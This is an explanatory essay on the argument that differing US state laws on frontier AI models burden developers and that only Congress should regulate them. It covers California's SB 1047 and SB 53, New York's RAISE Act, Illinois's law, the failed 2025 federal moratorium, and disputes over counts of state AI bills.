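# The regulatory patchwork argument against state laws on frontier AI

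## What the patchwork argument claims

The patchwork argument is an argument against US states regulating the most capable AI models. Its proponents say that states will write differing rules for the same few companies, that the differences will slow American developers down and raise their costs in a race with China, and that Congress alone should regulate such models. Fu and Phillips-Robins (2025) point out in *When Should Congress Preempt State AI Law?* that Congress had to decide many times before AI whether and how to displace state rules on a new technology.

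Congress has passed no law of its own on these models. Three states have, as AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) records. The accounting firm KPMG and Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) give the starting dates:

- California's SB 53: January 1, 2026
- New York's RAISE Act: January 1, 2027
- Illinois's SB 315: January 1, 2027

All three laws apply to developers of frontier models, which the statutes define as models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. The strictest requirements apply to large frontier developers, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. These companies must publish how they manage catastrophic risks and report serious incidents to the state, and Illinois also requires a yearly outside audit. Only California's law is in force until January 2027, so for now the patchwork of frontier laws is mostly a prediction.

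Preemption occurs when federal law displaces state law. Congress gets this power from the Constitution's supremacy clause, as Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI’s Preemption Request Highlights State Laws’ Downsides* (2025) explains. A federal ceiling is a rule that states may not exceed. The federal statute on medical devices, which Thierer (2025) of the free-market R Street Institute cited in written testimony to the House, works roughly this way, barring any state requirement "different from, or in addition to" the federal ones. A federal floor is a minimum that states may exceed, as many do with the minimum wage. A moratorium bans passing or enforcing state laws for a fixed period, and Congress can impose one with or without a federal rule in their place. Because a floor still lets states set different rules above it, people who object to differing rules need a ceiling or a moratorium.

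### The burden claim and the Congress-only claim

Representative Darrell Issa, a California Republican, made the argument in nearly its purest form while chairing a House hearing on September 18, 2025. He said America has to keep producing the next generation of AI, and "we cannot do it with a patchwork of conflicting State laws." According to the transcript, the House Judiciary Committee's *AI at a Crossroads* (2025), he also cited about a thousand state bills and warned that the country would either win in AI or lose its edge, with China copying whatever American firms invent. No state had yet enacted a frontier AI law when he spoke. California's governor signed one, SB 53, eleven days later.

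Issa treated two claims as one. The burden claim is that differing state rules are costly for developers. *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain* (Londono, 2026), written for the Cato Institute, calls a patchwork "costly, confusing, and self-defeating." President Trump's November 2025 call for "one Federal Standard" in place of 50 state regimes, quoted in *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption* (Jung, 2026), draws on the same worry. Most of this complaint would go away if every state passed the same text and read it the same way.

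The Congress-only claim is that states should not regulate frontier models at all, even if their laws agree. Ball and Rozenshtein (2024), in *Congress Should Preempt State AI Safety Legislation*, made it against SB 1047, an earlier California bill that the governor vetoed. They list the patchwork as one risk among others, and two of their objections would apply even if only one state legislated. The one they call "most fundamental" is that a state's view of how much risk to accept may not match the country's, and California, home to most of the leading laboratories, could decide for Americans who have no vote there. The other is that state legislators lack access to classified intelligence.

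Kevin Frazier, a law fellow at the University of Texas, made a similar argument as a witness at Issa's hearing. He said that training one frontier model for a single state and another for everyone else would be "a billion dollar undertaking," so a state rule about training becomes a national rule in practice. In written testimony quoted in Route Fifty's *Lawmaker warns of ‘patchwork of indecision’ from state AI laws*, he concluded that developing frontier models is a national matter and that states may regulate how people use them within their borders.

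A person can also accept the burden claim and reject the Congress-only claim. Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, asked the hearing to imagine one state that requires no testing of a model, another that requires testing, a third that specifies 27 areas to test and a fourth that specifies 35. Neil Richards, a law professor who had come to oppose broad preemption, agreed that compliance would be "very challenging." He still wanted states to keep their power to legislate, and said he would welcome a reasonable federal statute. States can also reduce this burden themselves. New York's law at first differed markedly from California's, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, and an amendment signed in March 2026 brought the two into line. Future of Privacy Forum's *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53* finds that the remaining differences are small but real.

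These claims partly conflict. Thierer objects that firms everywhere will have to follow the most aggressive large state. If he is right, companies will converge on a single standard, and differences between state laws will burden them less. The objection that fifty states will impose fifty different sets of rules is therefore weaker to the extent that California sets the rules for everyone.

Each claim is tied to competition with China in a different way. Under the burden claim, compliance work slows American developers while Chinese ones catch up; Thierer compares the patchwork to shooting oneself in the foot at the start of a race. Under the Congress-only claim, one state could make a bad trade-off for a strategically important industry. Ball and Rozenshtein argue that AI companies commit their investments years ahead, so a delay of even a few years could do great damage, and they reject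 the idea of waiting to preempt state laws until a state overreaches. Both arguments depend on how much state law would delay a model's arrival, which nobody who spoke at the hearing estimated. Representative Jamie Raskin, a Maryland Democrat, also disputed the premise, saying that products built under American protections would compete better abroad.

The burden claim also depends on which companies bear the burden. Reason (2025), a libertarian magazine, concedes that incumbents with large legal departments can handle differing state laws, and argues that the harm falls on startups with little capital. Frazier's figures at the hearing were also about startups. A firm with about $55,000 a month to run on might pay outside lawyers $6,000 for a change to its privacy policy. This is a serious point about general AI and privacy laws, but it has little force against statutes whose main duties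 begin at $500 million in revenue.

### Duplicate, stacking and conflicting rules

"Conflicting" was Issa's word, and speakers in this debate often use it for any difference at all. Three situations need separating.

Two rules duplicate each other when the same act satisfies both. Davis Wright Tremaine notes that the Illinois law's definition of catastrophic risk is "virtually identical" to those in California and New York. One analysis of which risks count should therefore largely serve for all three. Rules stack when they differ but a company can meet them all. For example, a company that reports every incident within three days also complies in a state that allows fifteen. Rules conflict when obeying one means breaking another.

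The requirements of Lieu's four states are cumulative. A company can satisfy all four by testing every area on both lists, which means 35 areas if the longer list contains the shorter one and 62 if the lists don't overlap. The requirements would conflict only if one state prohibited a test or disclosure that another required. The International Center for Law and Economics asserts that overlapping state rules impose "contradictory operational demands," though its examples are broad bills on automated decisions and consumer protection.

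The distinction can be put formally. Let Sᵢ be the set of all the ways a company could behave that state i's law permits, and let c(x) be the yearly cost of behaving in way x. A company that wants to stay in every state must choose something in the overlap of the sets. The patchwork cost P is the cheapest conduct in the overlap minus the cheapest conduct under the single strictest law, where "strictest" means the law that would cost most to obey if it were the only one:

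P = min { c(x) : x in S₁ ∩ S₂ ∩ … ∩ Sₙ } − maxᵢ min { c(x) : x in Sᵢ }

P is never negative, because adding a law can only remove options. If no option complies with every law, the laws conflict, and the company has to leave a state or stop the activity that brings it under that state's law.

Subtracting the cost of complying with the strictest law leaves only the cost that comes from differences between states, because a company would pay the first amount even if the whole country adopted that one statute. This baseline also fits how companies are likely to behave, since the George Washington University Regulatory Studies Center expects many frontier developers to comply with the strictest common standard.

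Here is an example with three states. **All the numbers are invented**, in millions of dollars a year.

| Requirement | State A alone | State B alone | State C alone | All three at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published safety framework | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Incident reports | 0.5 (15 days) | 1.0 (3 days) | 0.5 (15 days) | 1.0 (3 days) |
| Outside audit | none | none | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Filing with the state | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
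| Total | 2.6 | 3.1 | 5.6 | 6.3 |

Complying with all three states costs the company 6.3 million. Adding up the states' separate totals would overstate this at 11.3 million, because the company writes its framework only once. Complying with State C alone would cost 5.6 million, so the patchwork adds 0.7 million, of which 0.5 million is for faster reporting and 0.2 million is for two extra filings.

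Stacking can still be expensive. If each state required its own auditor at 3.0 apiece and accepted no other state's, the overlap would cost 12.3, compared with 6.1 for State B, now the strictest. The patchwork cost would rise to 6.2 even though none of the laws conflicted. The laws would conflict if State A required full publication of a model's biological-weapons tests and State C prohibited it. A company could not obey both, however much it spent.

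In this example, a federal ceiling that copied State C's rules would save the company 0.7. A floor set at State A's level would save nothing, because B and C could keep their stricter rules. A moratorium with no federal rule would save the full 6.3, but 5.6 of that is the cost of having State C's protections at all. An objection that counts the whole 6.3 as the cost of the patchwork is therefore mostly an objection to regulation itself.

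The formula leaves out some costs. If a law is vague, a company doesn't know where its permitted set ends and may stay well inside it, which can be costly. Two attorneys general can interpret identical wording differently. Lawyers also have to track every legislature, including those that pass nothing. These costs belong in c(x), and they rise with the number of states even when the texts match.

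Good evidence for the burden claim would be a pair of provisions that no company can satisfy together, developers' accounts showing that complying with overlapping laws costs much more than complying with the strictest one, or a model whose release was delayed because two states had different requirements. Evidence that state laws continue to diverge would also help. The claim is weaker if one document satisfies several states' laws, if later laws copy earlier ones, or if the extra cost is trivial for frontier companies. In *A "patchwork" of AI laws is a feature, not a bug*, Gabriel Weinberg, founder of the search engine DuckDuckGo, calls compliance costs a rounding error for these companies and reports seeing no systematic evidence that state AI laws have slowed innovation, though he gives no figures for the costs.

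The Congress-only claim could survive all of that because it doesn't depend on P. A state rule that changed the model everyone else in the country receives would support it, as would a mistake that federal officials with classified information would have avoided. The claim is weaker where a state law requires disclosure but doesn't change the model.

### States as laboratories

The main reply to both claims is that differences between states are useful. At the hearing, Raskin cited Justice Louis Brandeis's idea of states as laboratories of democracy, in which states try different rules, people compare the results, and Congress draws on them when it writes a national law. States had rules on child labor, wages and pollution before Congress did, and Raskin thought it would have made no sense to wipe those out before Congress had its own. Richards argued that if Congress had barred states from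 regulating the internet in 2000, the country would have no data-breach notification laws and no broad requirement that websites publish privacy policies.

Frontier AI offers some support for this. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a Washington think tank's comparison of six state bills with European, international and industry frameworks, finds that the most demanding proposals failed and the modest ones became law. SB 1047 required developers to be able to shut a model down, but none of the later state bills did. California and New York dropped mandatory outside audits from their bills, while Illinois kept them. A bipartisan federal draft of June 2026, the Great American AI Act, took up the same core duties the states had settled on. But the states were laboratories only in a loose sense, because they tested which rules could pass more than which rules work. By CSIS's own account, industry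 opposition and bargaining did much to determine which proposals survived, and no state had years of results to compare.

Frazier answered that Brandeis meant experiments that put nobody outside the state at risk, and that a rule on training a frontier model cannot affect only one state, because developers don't train a separate model for each state. Representative Kevin Kiley, a California Republican, added that with a technology this powerful the country may get only one try. Thierer argues that if every firm follows the strictest state's rules, states can no longer test different policies. The argument is strong against state rules on how companies train models or what those models may do, but much weaker against a duty to publish a document. Frazier himself called SB 53 the "least bad" state bill he had seen on AI development and praised its disclosures and whistleblower protections,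 though he wanted them in federal law.

The other half of the reply is probably harder to answer. Comparing state laws with a well-drafted federal statute is unfair if no such statute is coming. Before the 2026 midterm elections, the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) judged that the preemption debate in Congress would most likely produce nothing. Weinberg points out that Congress has not passed a general privacy law since the internet began. On this view, preempting now means replacing imperfect state rules with none, while the technology is changing quickly and legislators most need to see several approaches tried in parallel. Richards could think of no precedent for displacing state laws on a subject while Congress decided what to do.

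Someone can hold this position and still want Congress to act. Weinberg asks for a federal floor on the largest risks. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, rates the Great American AI Act as the best federal frontier framework yet proposed, but finds it worse than nothing as written because it would override so much state law. When Representative Zoe Lofgren, a California Democrat, objected to preempting state laws with nothing ready to replace them, even Issa agreed that preemption "without a solution" would not be well received.

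## California's SB 1047: the first call to leave frontier AI to Congress

A year earlier, in August 2024, Lofgren had taken the other side of a similar question when she urged California to drop SB 1047. The bill, by State Senator Scott Wiener, addressed catastrophic risks from the largest AI models, and she opposed it partly because she thought the state should defer to Congress. OpenAI (2024) also opposed the bill in a letter to Wiener that month, calling for federal policies instead of "a patchwork of state laws." No state had a frontier AI law at the time. The legislature passed the bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 29.

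### What SB 1047 would have required

The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered models whose training used more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million at market prices for cloud computing. It also covered models made by fine-tuning a covered model (training it further on new data), if the fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. Unlike the later state laws, it had no revenue test. Wiener's office said the covered models would be substantially more powerful than any that existed at the time, according to Government Technology's *Members of U.S. Congress Urge Veto of California AI Bill*.

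Before training a model, a developer had to protect it against theft and misuse, publish a safety protocol with sensitive passages removed, and be able to carry out a "full shutdown," which meant stopping the training and every copy the developer controlled, but not copies that other people had downloaded. Before release, the developer had to assess whether the model could cause or enable a "critical harm," such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. It could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm. It also had to report safety incidents to the state attorney general within 72 hours and, from 2026, hire an outside auditor every year.

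The bill also put duties on companies that run large computing clusters. When a customer used enough computing power to train a covered model, the operator had to identify the customer, assess whether they planned to train one, keep records for seven years and be able to shut down the customer's work. CSIS notes that California and New York later put duties only on developers.

The attorney general could sue for violations. If a violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the maximum penalty was 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, or 30 percent for a repeat violation. For a model just over the $100 million threshold, those maximums would be about $10 million and $30 million.

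The bill deferred to federal authorities in some respects. Developers had to consider guidance from the National Institute of Standards and Technology and from the US AI Safety Institute, which later became CAISI. The bill's requirements did not apply where they strictly conflicted with a federal contract or where federal law preempted them. But the bill had no deemed compliance provision, so a company that met a federal standard would still have had to meet California's. OpenAI asked California for such a provision in 2025, when the legislature was considering SB 53.

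### Why OpenAI and Lofgren wanted Congress to decide

OpenAI's leading argument was about national security. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, wrote that risks from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons should be handled by federal bodies with the relevant expertise, including the National Security Council, the Commerce Department and the intelligence agencies. He objected to giving enforcement to California's attorney general and a new state Board of Frontier Models. He also warned that if states competed with Washington for the few available experts, neither would have enough.

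The duty to consider federal guidance partly answered this objection. But if a developer and the attorney general disagreed about whether a model's biological-weapons risk was unreasonable, a court would still have to decide, in a case brought by state officials who might never have seen the relevant intelligence. The argument that experts are scarce is weaker against a single state, because one board would hardly leave federal agencies short of experts, though twenty boards might. California's board would have had nine members, including one specialist each in weapons, AI safety and infrastructure security.

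On August 19, Lofgren and Anna Eshoo, another California Democrat in the House, made the argument from interstate reach in a letter to the speaker of the California State Assembly (Lofgren and Eshoo, 2024). They argued that if California restricted the open release of a model, someone could release it in another state and Californians could download it from there. They added that AI also crosses national borders and that only the federal government can negotiate rules with other countries. They concluded that on this subject "state legislative bodies should defer to the federal legislative efforts."

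This is nearly the reverse of the complaint Frazier made a year later. He feared that a California rule would bind the whole country, while Lofgren and Eshoo thought it would be too easy to avoid. Each could be right about different developers. Wiener said the bill applied to any company doing business in California, wherever it had its headquarters, so the large laboratories could not escape it by moving. A group with no business in the state perhaps could. For a large company that publishes its models openly, the ban on risky releases would in effect have been national, because nobody can put a file on the internet for 49 states. (Whether the Constitution lets a state law reach that far is a separate question.)

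Lofgren and Eshoo recalled defending California's privacy laws and its exemption under the Clean Air Act against preemption, but said this case was different because the federal interest was "substantial." Interstate reach can't explain the difference by itself, since personal data and air pollution also cross state lines. Their argument must therefore rest mainly on national security and foreign relations.

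Members of Congress who wrote against the bill objected mostly to its contents. In her first letter, dated August 7 and published by House Science Committee Democrats (2024), Lofgren mentioned her committee's jurisdiction over AI but argued that the bill was bad policy. Eight California Democrats asked Newsom to veto the bill on August 15. Their main complaints, according to Roll Call's *Members of Congress pushed back on California’s AI bill* (2024), were that methods for testing AI were immature and that the bill would harm open-source software. Only Lofgren and Eshoo signed the letter asking California to defer.

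OpenAI's remaining reason was that the country needs one standard. Kwon wrote that federal policies would give laboratories certainty, foster innovation and help the United States stay ahead of China. He compared AI to the telephone and the internet, which he said the federal government mostly regulates. He did not give an example of two state rules that might differ or estimate what the differences would cost.

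He also left some subjects to the states, including deepfakes and bias in hiring. States were already legislating on those subjects, so the exception was odd if differing rules were his main worry. Colorado had passed a law on AI discrimination in May 2024, as the law blog Inside Global Tech notes. Newsom signed 17 other AI bills that session, and a lawyer quoted in Roll Call listed deepfakes, labeling and data transparency among their subjects. By contrast, no other state had a law on frontier models. OpenAI's case therefore rested mainly on the claim that frontier AI should be left to Congress, and the patchwork argument was a supporting point.

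### Wiener's reply

Senator Scott Wiener agreed that a federal law would be better. Early in 2024 he told KQED, a San Francisco public broadcaster, that he would love to have one but Congress had not come close to passing it. He repeated this in *Senator Wiener Responds to OpenAI Opposition to SB 1047* (2024), a press release from his office. He wrote that if California had followed OpenAI's reasoning in the past, it would never have passed its data privacy law, and Californians would have had no protection for their data while they waited for Congress.

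OpenAI and Wiener disagreed mostly about what a state should do before Congress acted. OpenAI answered that federal work was under way, citing President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI and three bills it had endorsed. One bill would have given the AI Safety Institute the backing of Congress, another would have widened access to research computing, and the third was about AI education. As OpenAI described them, none would have required a developer to test a model before releasing it, and a later president could undo the executive order. Wiener had the stronger argument, because nothing on OpenAI's list was a lasting substitute for the duties in SB 1047.

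The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) complained that the bill would duplicate federal efforts. Any duplication would have added little cost, since the same test or document could have served both governments.

In *Setting the Record Straight*, Sunny Gandhi of Encode Justice, a youth advocacy group that co-sponsored the bill, told the members of Congress who objected that if they thought state action inappropriate, they could pass a federal law to preempt it. This is a good answer to a legislator who dislikes a state law, but a weaker one to a company, which would have to comply until Congress acted. Ball and Rozenshtein thought even a few years of that could do lasting damage.

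Wiener also replied that the bill asked large laboratories to do "what they've already committed to doing," which was to test their models for catastrophic risks. OpenAI's letter supports this, since Kwon listed the company among those that had given the White House voluntary commitments on safety and evaluations. A company that keeps such a commitment loses little when the law requires testing. But Wiener was describing only part of his bill, which also included yearly audits, penalties and a ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk. Testing a model is a much smaller commitment than letting a state forbid its release.

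He also said that OpenAI had not criticized a single provision. That is slightly too strong, because Kwon objected to the enforcement role of the attorney general and the new board. Kwon did not argue, however, that the safety duties themselves were unworkable.

Developers were also divided. On August 21, the same day as OpenAI's letter, Anthropic (2024) told Newsom that the amended bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs," though it said it was not certain of this. So at least one leading developer did not consider a state law on frontier models harmful in itself.

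### Newsom's veto message

The veto gave OpenAI and Lofgren the result they wanted, but Newsom rejected their argument about jurisdiction. In his message to the State Senate, Newsom (2024) never mentioned a patchwork, and he disagreed with anyone who thought California had no role in regulating the technology's national security implications. "A California-only approach may well be warranted," he wrote, "especially absent federal action by Congress," provided it rested on evidence and science. His use of "especially" implies that he thought inaction in Congress strengthened the case for a state law but was not a condition for one.

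He objected to the bill's design. He argued that covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, since smaller specialized models might prove equally or more dangerous. He also faulted the bill for ignoring how a system is used. A large model would face strict standards even for basic functions, whether or not it was deployed in a high-risk setting. And he wanted rules based on an empirical analysis of where AI capabilities were heading, which he thought SB 1047 lacked.

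Newsom cited the federal AI Safety Institute's forthcoming national security guidance as an example of the evidence-based approach he wanted, but he did not suggest that California should wait for it. He also noted that 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies were in California, which he took as a reason for the state to regulate responsibly. Ball and Rozenshtein took the same concentration as a reason to leave regulation to Congress, because California would otherwise be deciding for everyone else.

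Newsom had heard from many opponents of the bill, and his veto message may not give all his reasons. One reason it does give fits poorly with his decision a year later to sign SB 53, which also identifies frontier models by 10^26 operations. Newsom had not agreed to wait for Congress, but he was prepared to wait for the better evidence he had requested. After the veto, he commissioned an expert report on frontier AI policy, which CSIS says appeared in June 2025.

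### What the forecast predicted

With only one state law, the patchwork cost defined earlier is zero, because the cheapest way to obey every law is the cheapest way to obey that one. Any costs to developers on SB 1047's first day would have come from its own requirements. OpenAI was predicting a patchwork based on what other states would do, but it did not say how many states it expected to act, or when.

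The letters still contain several predictions that later events can support or undermine. Neither OpenAI nor Lofgren proposed any tests, so the ones in this table are inferences from those predictions.

| Prediction | Who made it | What would support it | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| States will pass a patchwork of frontier laws | OpenAI | Obeying all of them costs much more than obeying the strictest | Later laws copy earlier ones |
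| States will compete with federal agencies for scarce experts | OpenAI | State offices hire specialists whom federal agencies need | States keep small staffs and rely on federal guidance |
| Companies may incorporate elsewhere or withhold models from California | Lofgren | A developer leaves or withholds a model and cites the state's law | Californians get the same models at the same time as everyone else |
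| Federal action on AI governance is coming | Lofgren | Congress passes a law on frontier models | States remain the only ones with such laws |

Newsom's veto makes the prediction about companies leaving harder to judge. If developers stay in California under a lighter law, that doesn't show they would have stayed under SB 1047, which could have stopped them from releasing a model. The prediction about experts is also harder to judge, because the veto ended the plan for a Board of Frontier Models.

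On the day of the veto, Lofgren said that "Congress and the Administration are both moving on AI governance," according to House Science Committee Democrats' *Ranking Member Lofgren Commends Governor Newsom for Veto of Over-Restrictive California AI Bill* (2024). Within days, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation wrote to the members of Congress who had sought the veto and asked them to lead on a federal law. In a passage quoted in Bloomberg Law's *Vetoed California AI Bill Renews Pressure for Congress to Act* (2024), the group reminded them that they had cited ongoing federal work as the alternative to SB 1047. The Trump administration then abandoned the approach of Biden's executive order. CSIS, whose analysis runs through June 2026, found that states were still legislating without a federal framework.

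## The proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws and the count of a thousand bills

In May 2025, House Republicans tried to stop states from regulating AI for ten years by adding a moratorium to the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, President Trump's tax and spending bill. They included no federal AI rules to replace the state ones. Supporters pointed to the number of AI bills in state legislatures, which they put at about a thousand. No state yet had a law on frontier models, so the moratorium would have immediately blocked only laws on other subjects.

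### The House and Senate texts

The House Energy and Commerce Committee approved the first version on May 13. It barred state and local governments from enforcing "any law or regulation regulating" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems for ten years, according to the text quoted by the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank. States could still have passed such laws, but they would have had little reason to. The House passed the bill by 215 votes to 214 on May 22. By then, IAPP reported, the moratorium had been changed to cover only AI "entered into interstate commerce" and to exempt criminal penalties.

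The text also exempted laws that make AI easier to adopt and laws of general application, such as a fraud statute that isn't specific to AI. The ban was still broad. Haykel (2025), in *Federal Preemption of AI Regulation*, a paper for Americans for Responsible Innovation, points to the text's definition of an automated decision system, which covered any process derived from statistical modeling or data analytics that produces a score, classification or recommendation and materially influences a human decision.

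Haykel assessed how likely the moratorium was to block various enacted state laws. Haykel thought it probably would have blocked an Illinois law against discriminatory use of AI in hiring and a Utah law that makes some businesses disclose when a customer is dealing with AI. It might also have blocked Texas's privacy law, because that law lets people opt out of automated profiling. Haykel thought New Hampshire's limits on how state agencies use AI would probably survive, since they don't appear to regulate interstate commerce. But Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, listed the same New Hampshire law among those the moratorium would block in *Summary of AI Moratorium Provisions and Impacts on State Laws*. Since even two opponents of the moratorium disagreed about this short statute, courts probably would have too.

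The Senate planned to pass the bill through budget reconciliation, a procedure that needs only a simple majority but excludes provisions that are mainly about policy rather than the budget. Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chaired the Commerce Committee, therefore turned the moratorium into a condition on federal broadband grants. Under his text of June 5, a state would have had to pause its AI laws for ten years to qualify for a share of $500 million in new funding for AI infrastructure. Cruz's text also dropped the exemption for criminal laws. *Moratoriums and Federal Preemption of State Artificial Intelligence Laws Pose Serious Risks* (Alvarez, 2025) warns that this change could have blocked a Utah law that extends the definition of child sexual abuse material to AI-generated images.

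Senators disagreed about how much money a state would lose by refusing. Cruz called the $500 million program optional. Cantwell said the text put the whole $42 billion broadband program at risk, and Arnold and Bullock (2025) of the Institute for Law & AI thought a court would most likely read it that way. On June 27 the Senate parliamentarian, who advises on the chamber's rules, allowed the provision as long as it applied only to the $500 million, according to Axios' *Senate parliamentarian approves revised state AI pause* (2025).

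The ban's effect on the patchwork depended on which sum was at stake. If it was $500 million, an even share would have been $10 million a state, which California or New York could easily have given up to keep its laws. The states most likely to regulate frontier models would then have carried on, and the patchwork would have remained. If it was $42 billion, few states could have afforded to refuse, but then the program would hardly have been optional.

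### The compromise and the vote

Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, wanted to protect state laws on children's safety and on recording artists, including her own state's ELVIS Act, which covers imitations of a person's voice. On June 29 she and Cruz agreed on a five-year version of the ban. It exempted laws on those subjects, among others, provided they dealt with AI "without undue or disproportionate burden."

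Arnold and Bullock (2025), in *The AI Moratorium*, concluded that the proviso probably cancelled the exemption. The burden of the ELVIS Act falls almost entirely on AI companies, so a company could argue that the burden was disproportionate, and the text would probably have let companies sue. The R Street Institute, Thierer's employer, defended the deal in *The Blackburn-Cruz AI Regulatory Pause Compromise Offers a Path Forward*, which describes the change as only adding examples to an exemption for general laws. Arnold and Bullock's reading seems better, because a law written about AI imitations is hard to call general.

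The table shows the likely reach of each text, mostly as these critics read it.

| | House text (May 22) | First Senate text (June 5) | Compromise (June 29) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 10 years | 10 years | 5 years |
| States bound | All | Those taking the broadband money | Those taking the broadband money |
| Frontier laws like SB 1047 | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked |
| Civil laws aimed at AI, like Colorado's on discrimination | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked |
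| Criminal laws aimed at AI | Exempt | Not exempt | No general exemption |
| Laws on child safety and performers' voices | Blocked if aimed at AI, unless criminal | Blocked if aimed at AI | Exempt only if the burden on AI is not "undue or disproportionate" |

Blackburn abandoned the deal on June 30. In a statement that Axios (2025) published, she said the language was "not acceptable to those who need these protections the most." She added that Congress could not block state laws until it had passed its own on children's online safety and privacy. Early on July 1, the Senate voted 99 to 1 for an amendment by Blackburn, Cantwell and others to remove the moratorium. Only Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, voted to keep it. MeriTalk, a government technology news site, reported that Cruz himself voted to remove it.

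The opposition was less complete than the margin suggests. Alvarez, who opposed the moratorium, thinks it failed because of poor drafting and the reconciliation rules rather than because nearly every senator rejected the idea. Blackburn's statement supports this, since she asked for "federally preemptive legislation" on other subjects and her stated reasons were about children, performers and conservatives. The vote is therefore weak evidence of how many senators would have supported preempting only state laws on frontier models.

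### The Republican split and the autumn revival

Republican supporters of the moratorium made the patchwork argument about AI in general. Fortune (2025) quoted Senator Bernie Moreno of Ohio in May as saying, "You can't have a patchwork of 50 states." The Senate Commerce Committee's *ICYMI* collects statements from manufacturers' and retailers' associations that backed the moratorium in similar terms. Most of these associations' members use AI and would never train a frontier model.

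Other Republicans saw the proposal as a threat to the states or a favor to large technology companies. According to Inside Privacy, a law firm's blog, 17 Republican governors opposed it, along with 40 state attorneys general and legislators from all 50 states. The Senate Commerce Committee (2025) published a list of opponents that includes the Heritage Foundation, a leading conservative think tank. The committee also reproduced remarks in which Steve Bannon, a former Trump adviser, and the activist Mike Davis attacked the compromise for a "semi-truck sized" loophole that they said would end protections for children and content creators.

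The split originated in the states, where Republican legislators had written some of the laws at risk, including Utah's disclosure law. In June, Sarah Lightner, a Michigan Republican, introduced a frontier AI bill.

Cruz tried again in September with a legislative framework for AI. He released it alongside the SANDBOX Act, a bill that would let AI companies ask the government to suspend federal rules that hindered them. That month Representative Baumgartner introduced the *American Artificial Intelligence Leadership and Uniformity Act* (2025), which combined a temporary moratorium on state laws with a federal action plan.

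The most serious attempt came in November, when House leaders considered adding preemption to the National Defense Authorization Act, the must-pass annual defense bill. Trump urged them to add it. Bullock (2025), in *AI Federalism*, noted on November 24, four days after Republicans began their push, that nobody had published the text. The procedure was also harder than in July, because a provision outside reconciliation generally needs 60 votes in the Senate.

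Republicans were divided again, with Marjorie Taylor Greene, Thomas Massie and Chip Roy objecting in the House on grounds of federalism and Blackburn and Josh Hawley of Missouri opposed in the Senate, according to Reason's *Leaving AI Regulation to the States Could Strangle AI* (2025). In early December, Steve Scalise, the House majority leader, conceded that the defense bill "wasn't the best place" for preemption. Trump turned to an executive order later that month, and members of Congress returned to the idea in 2026 with bills that included a three-year preemption proposal.

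### Who counted a thousand bills

Four days before the House committee's vote, Frazier and Thierer (2025) wrote in *1,000 AI Bills*, an article for the legal site Lawfare, that legislators had introduced a thousand AI bills in just over four months. They did not say who had counted the bills, and their figure included some federal ones. Issa used a similar number at his September hearing. In 2026 David Sacks, the White House's lead adviser on AI, cited 1,200 new bills as a sign that the states were each taking a different approach.

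The figure of a thousand is about right as a count of all bills related to AI. MultiState, a firm that tracks legislation for clients, counted 1,208 state bills in 2025 (*How Deepfake Regulation Dominated State AI Policy in 2025*), under a broad definition that includes study committees, budget items, driverless cars and facial recognition. *Debunking The Deregulators* (Winters and Weiland, 2025), an analysis for the Consumer Federation of America, found 1,065 in a Vanderbilt University database built from legislative records. It also cites an IAPP tracker that lists only general rules for private organizations. Future of Privacy Forum's *The State of State AI* counts bills that could directly or indirectly affect how private companies develop or use AI.

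| Count for 2025 | What it includes | Bills | Became law |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiState, full year | Anything related to AI | 1,208 | 144 |
| Vanderbilt data in Winters and Weiland, to August | All state AI bills active that year | 1,065 | 219 |
| Future of Privacy Forum | Bills affecting private development or use | 210 | 20, including some awaiting signature |
| IAPP tracker in Winters and Weiland, to July | General rules for private organizations | 56 | 6 |

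The first two counts have similar numbers of bills but very different numbers of laws, so even the number of "AI laws" depends heavily on who is counting. *The Bottleneck in AI Governance*, by Khan, Akengin and colleagues, analyzes 1,419 state AI bills from 2017 to 2026, only a little more than MultiState finds in 2025 alone.

The most useful recount, MultiState's *2025 Enacted AI Laws* (2025), sorts the laws by what they require. By November 21, 1,136 bills had produced 136 laws, and 110 of those put no duties on private companies that build or use AI. Many of the 110 restricted deepfakes, some governed only public agencies, and others took steps such as setting up a task force. The remaining 26 laws, about 2 percent of the bills introduced, had specific requirements for private developers or users. (The 2 percent is slightly too low, because MultiState counted New York's paired House and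 Senate bills twice when introduced and once when enacted.) Most of the 26 were narrow, such as limits on insurers' use of AI to deny medical care. The only frontier safety law among them was SB 53, and New York enacted a second, the RAISE Act, in December.

There were also few frontier bills. In *The State of State AI Law*, Phillips-Robins and Singer (2025) identified three important ones that July, in California, New York and Michigan. Frazier and Thierer also mentioned bills in Illinois and Massachusetts. The three main bills all required developers to publish safety protocols, but only Michigan's required a yearly outside audit and only New York's barred releases that posed an unreasonable risk. A developer could have complied with all three, so these differences would have added requirements without creating conflicts. In September, Fu and Phillips-Robins called the threat of conflicting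 state laws on model development "plausible, but unrealized."

Even some supporters of preemption doubted the count of a thousand bills. Winters and Weiland report that Dean Ball, who had called for preemption with Rozenshtein in 2024 and later joined the White House science office, said only a few dozen of the bills were substantive regulation.

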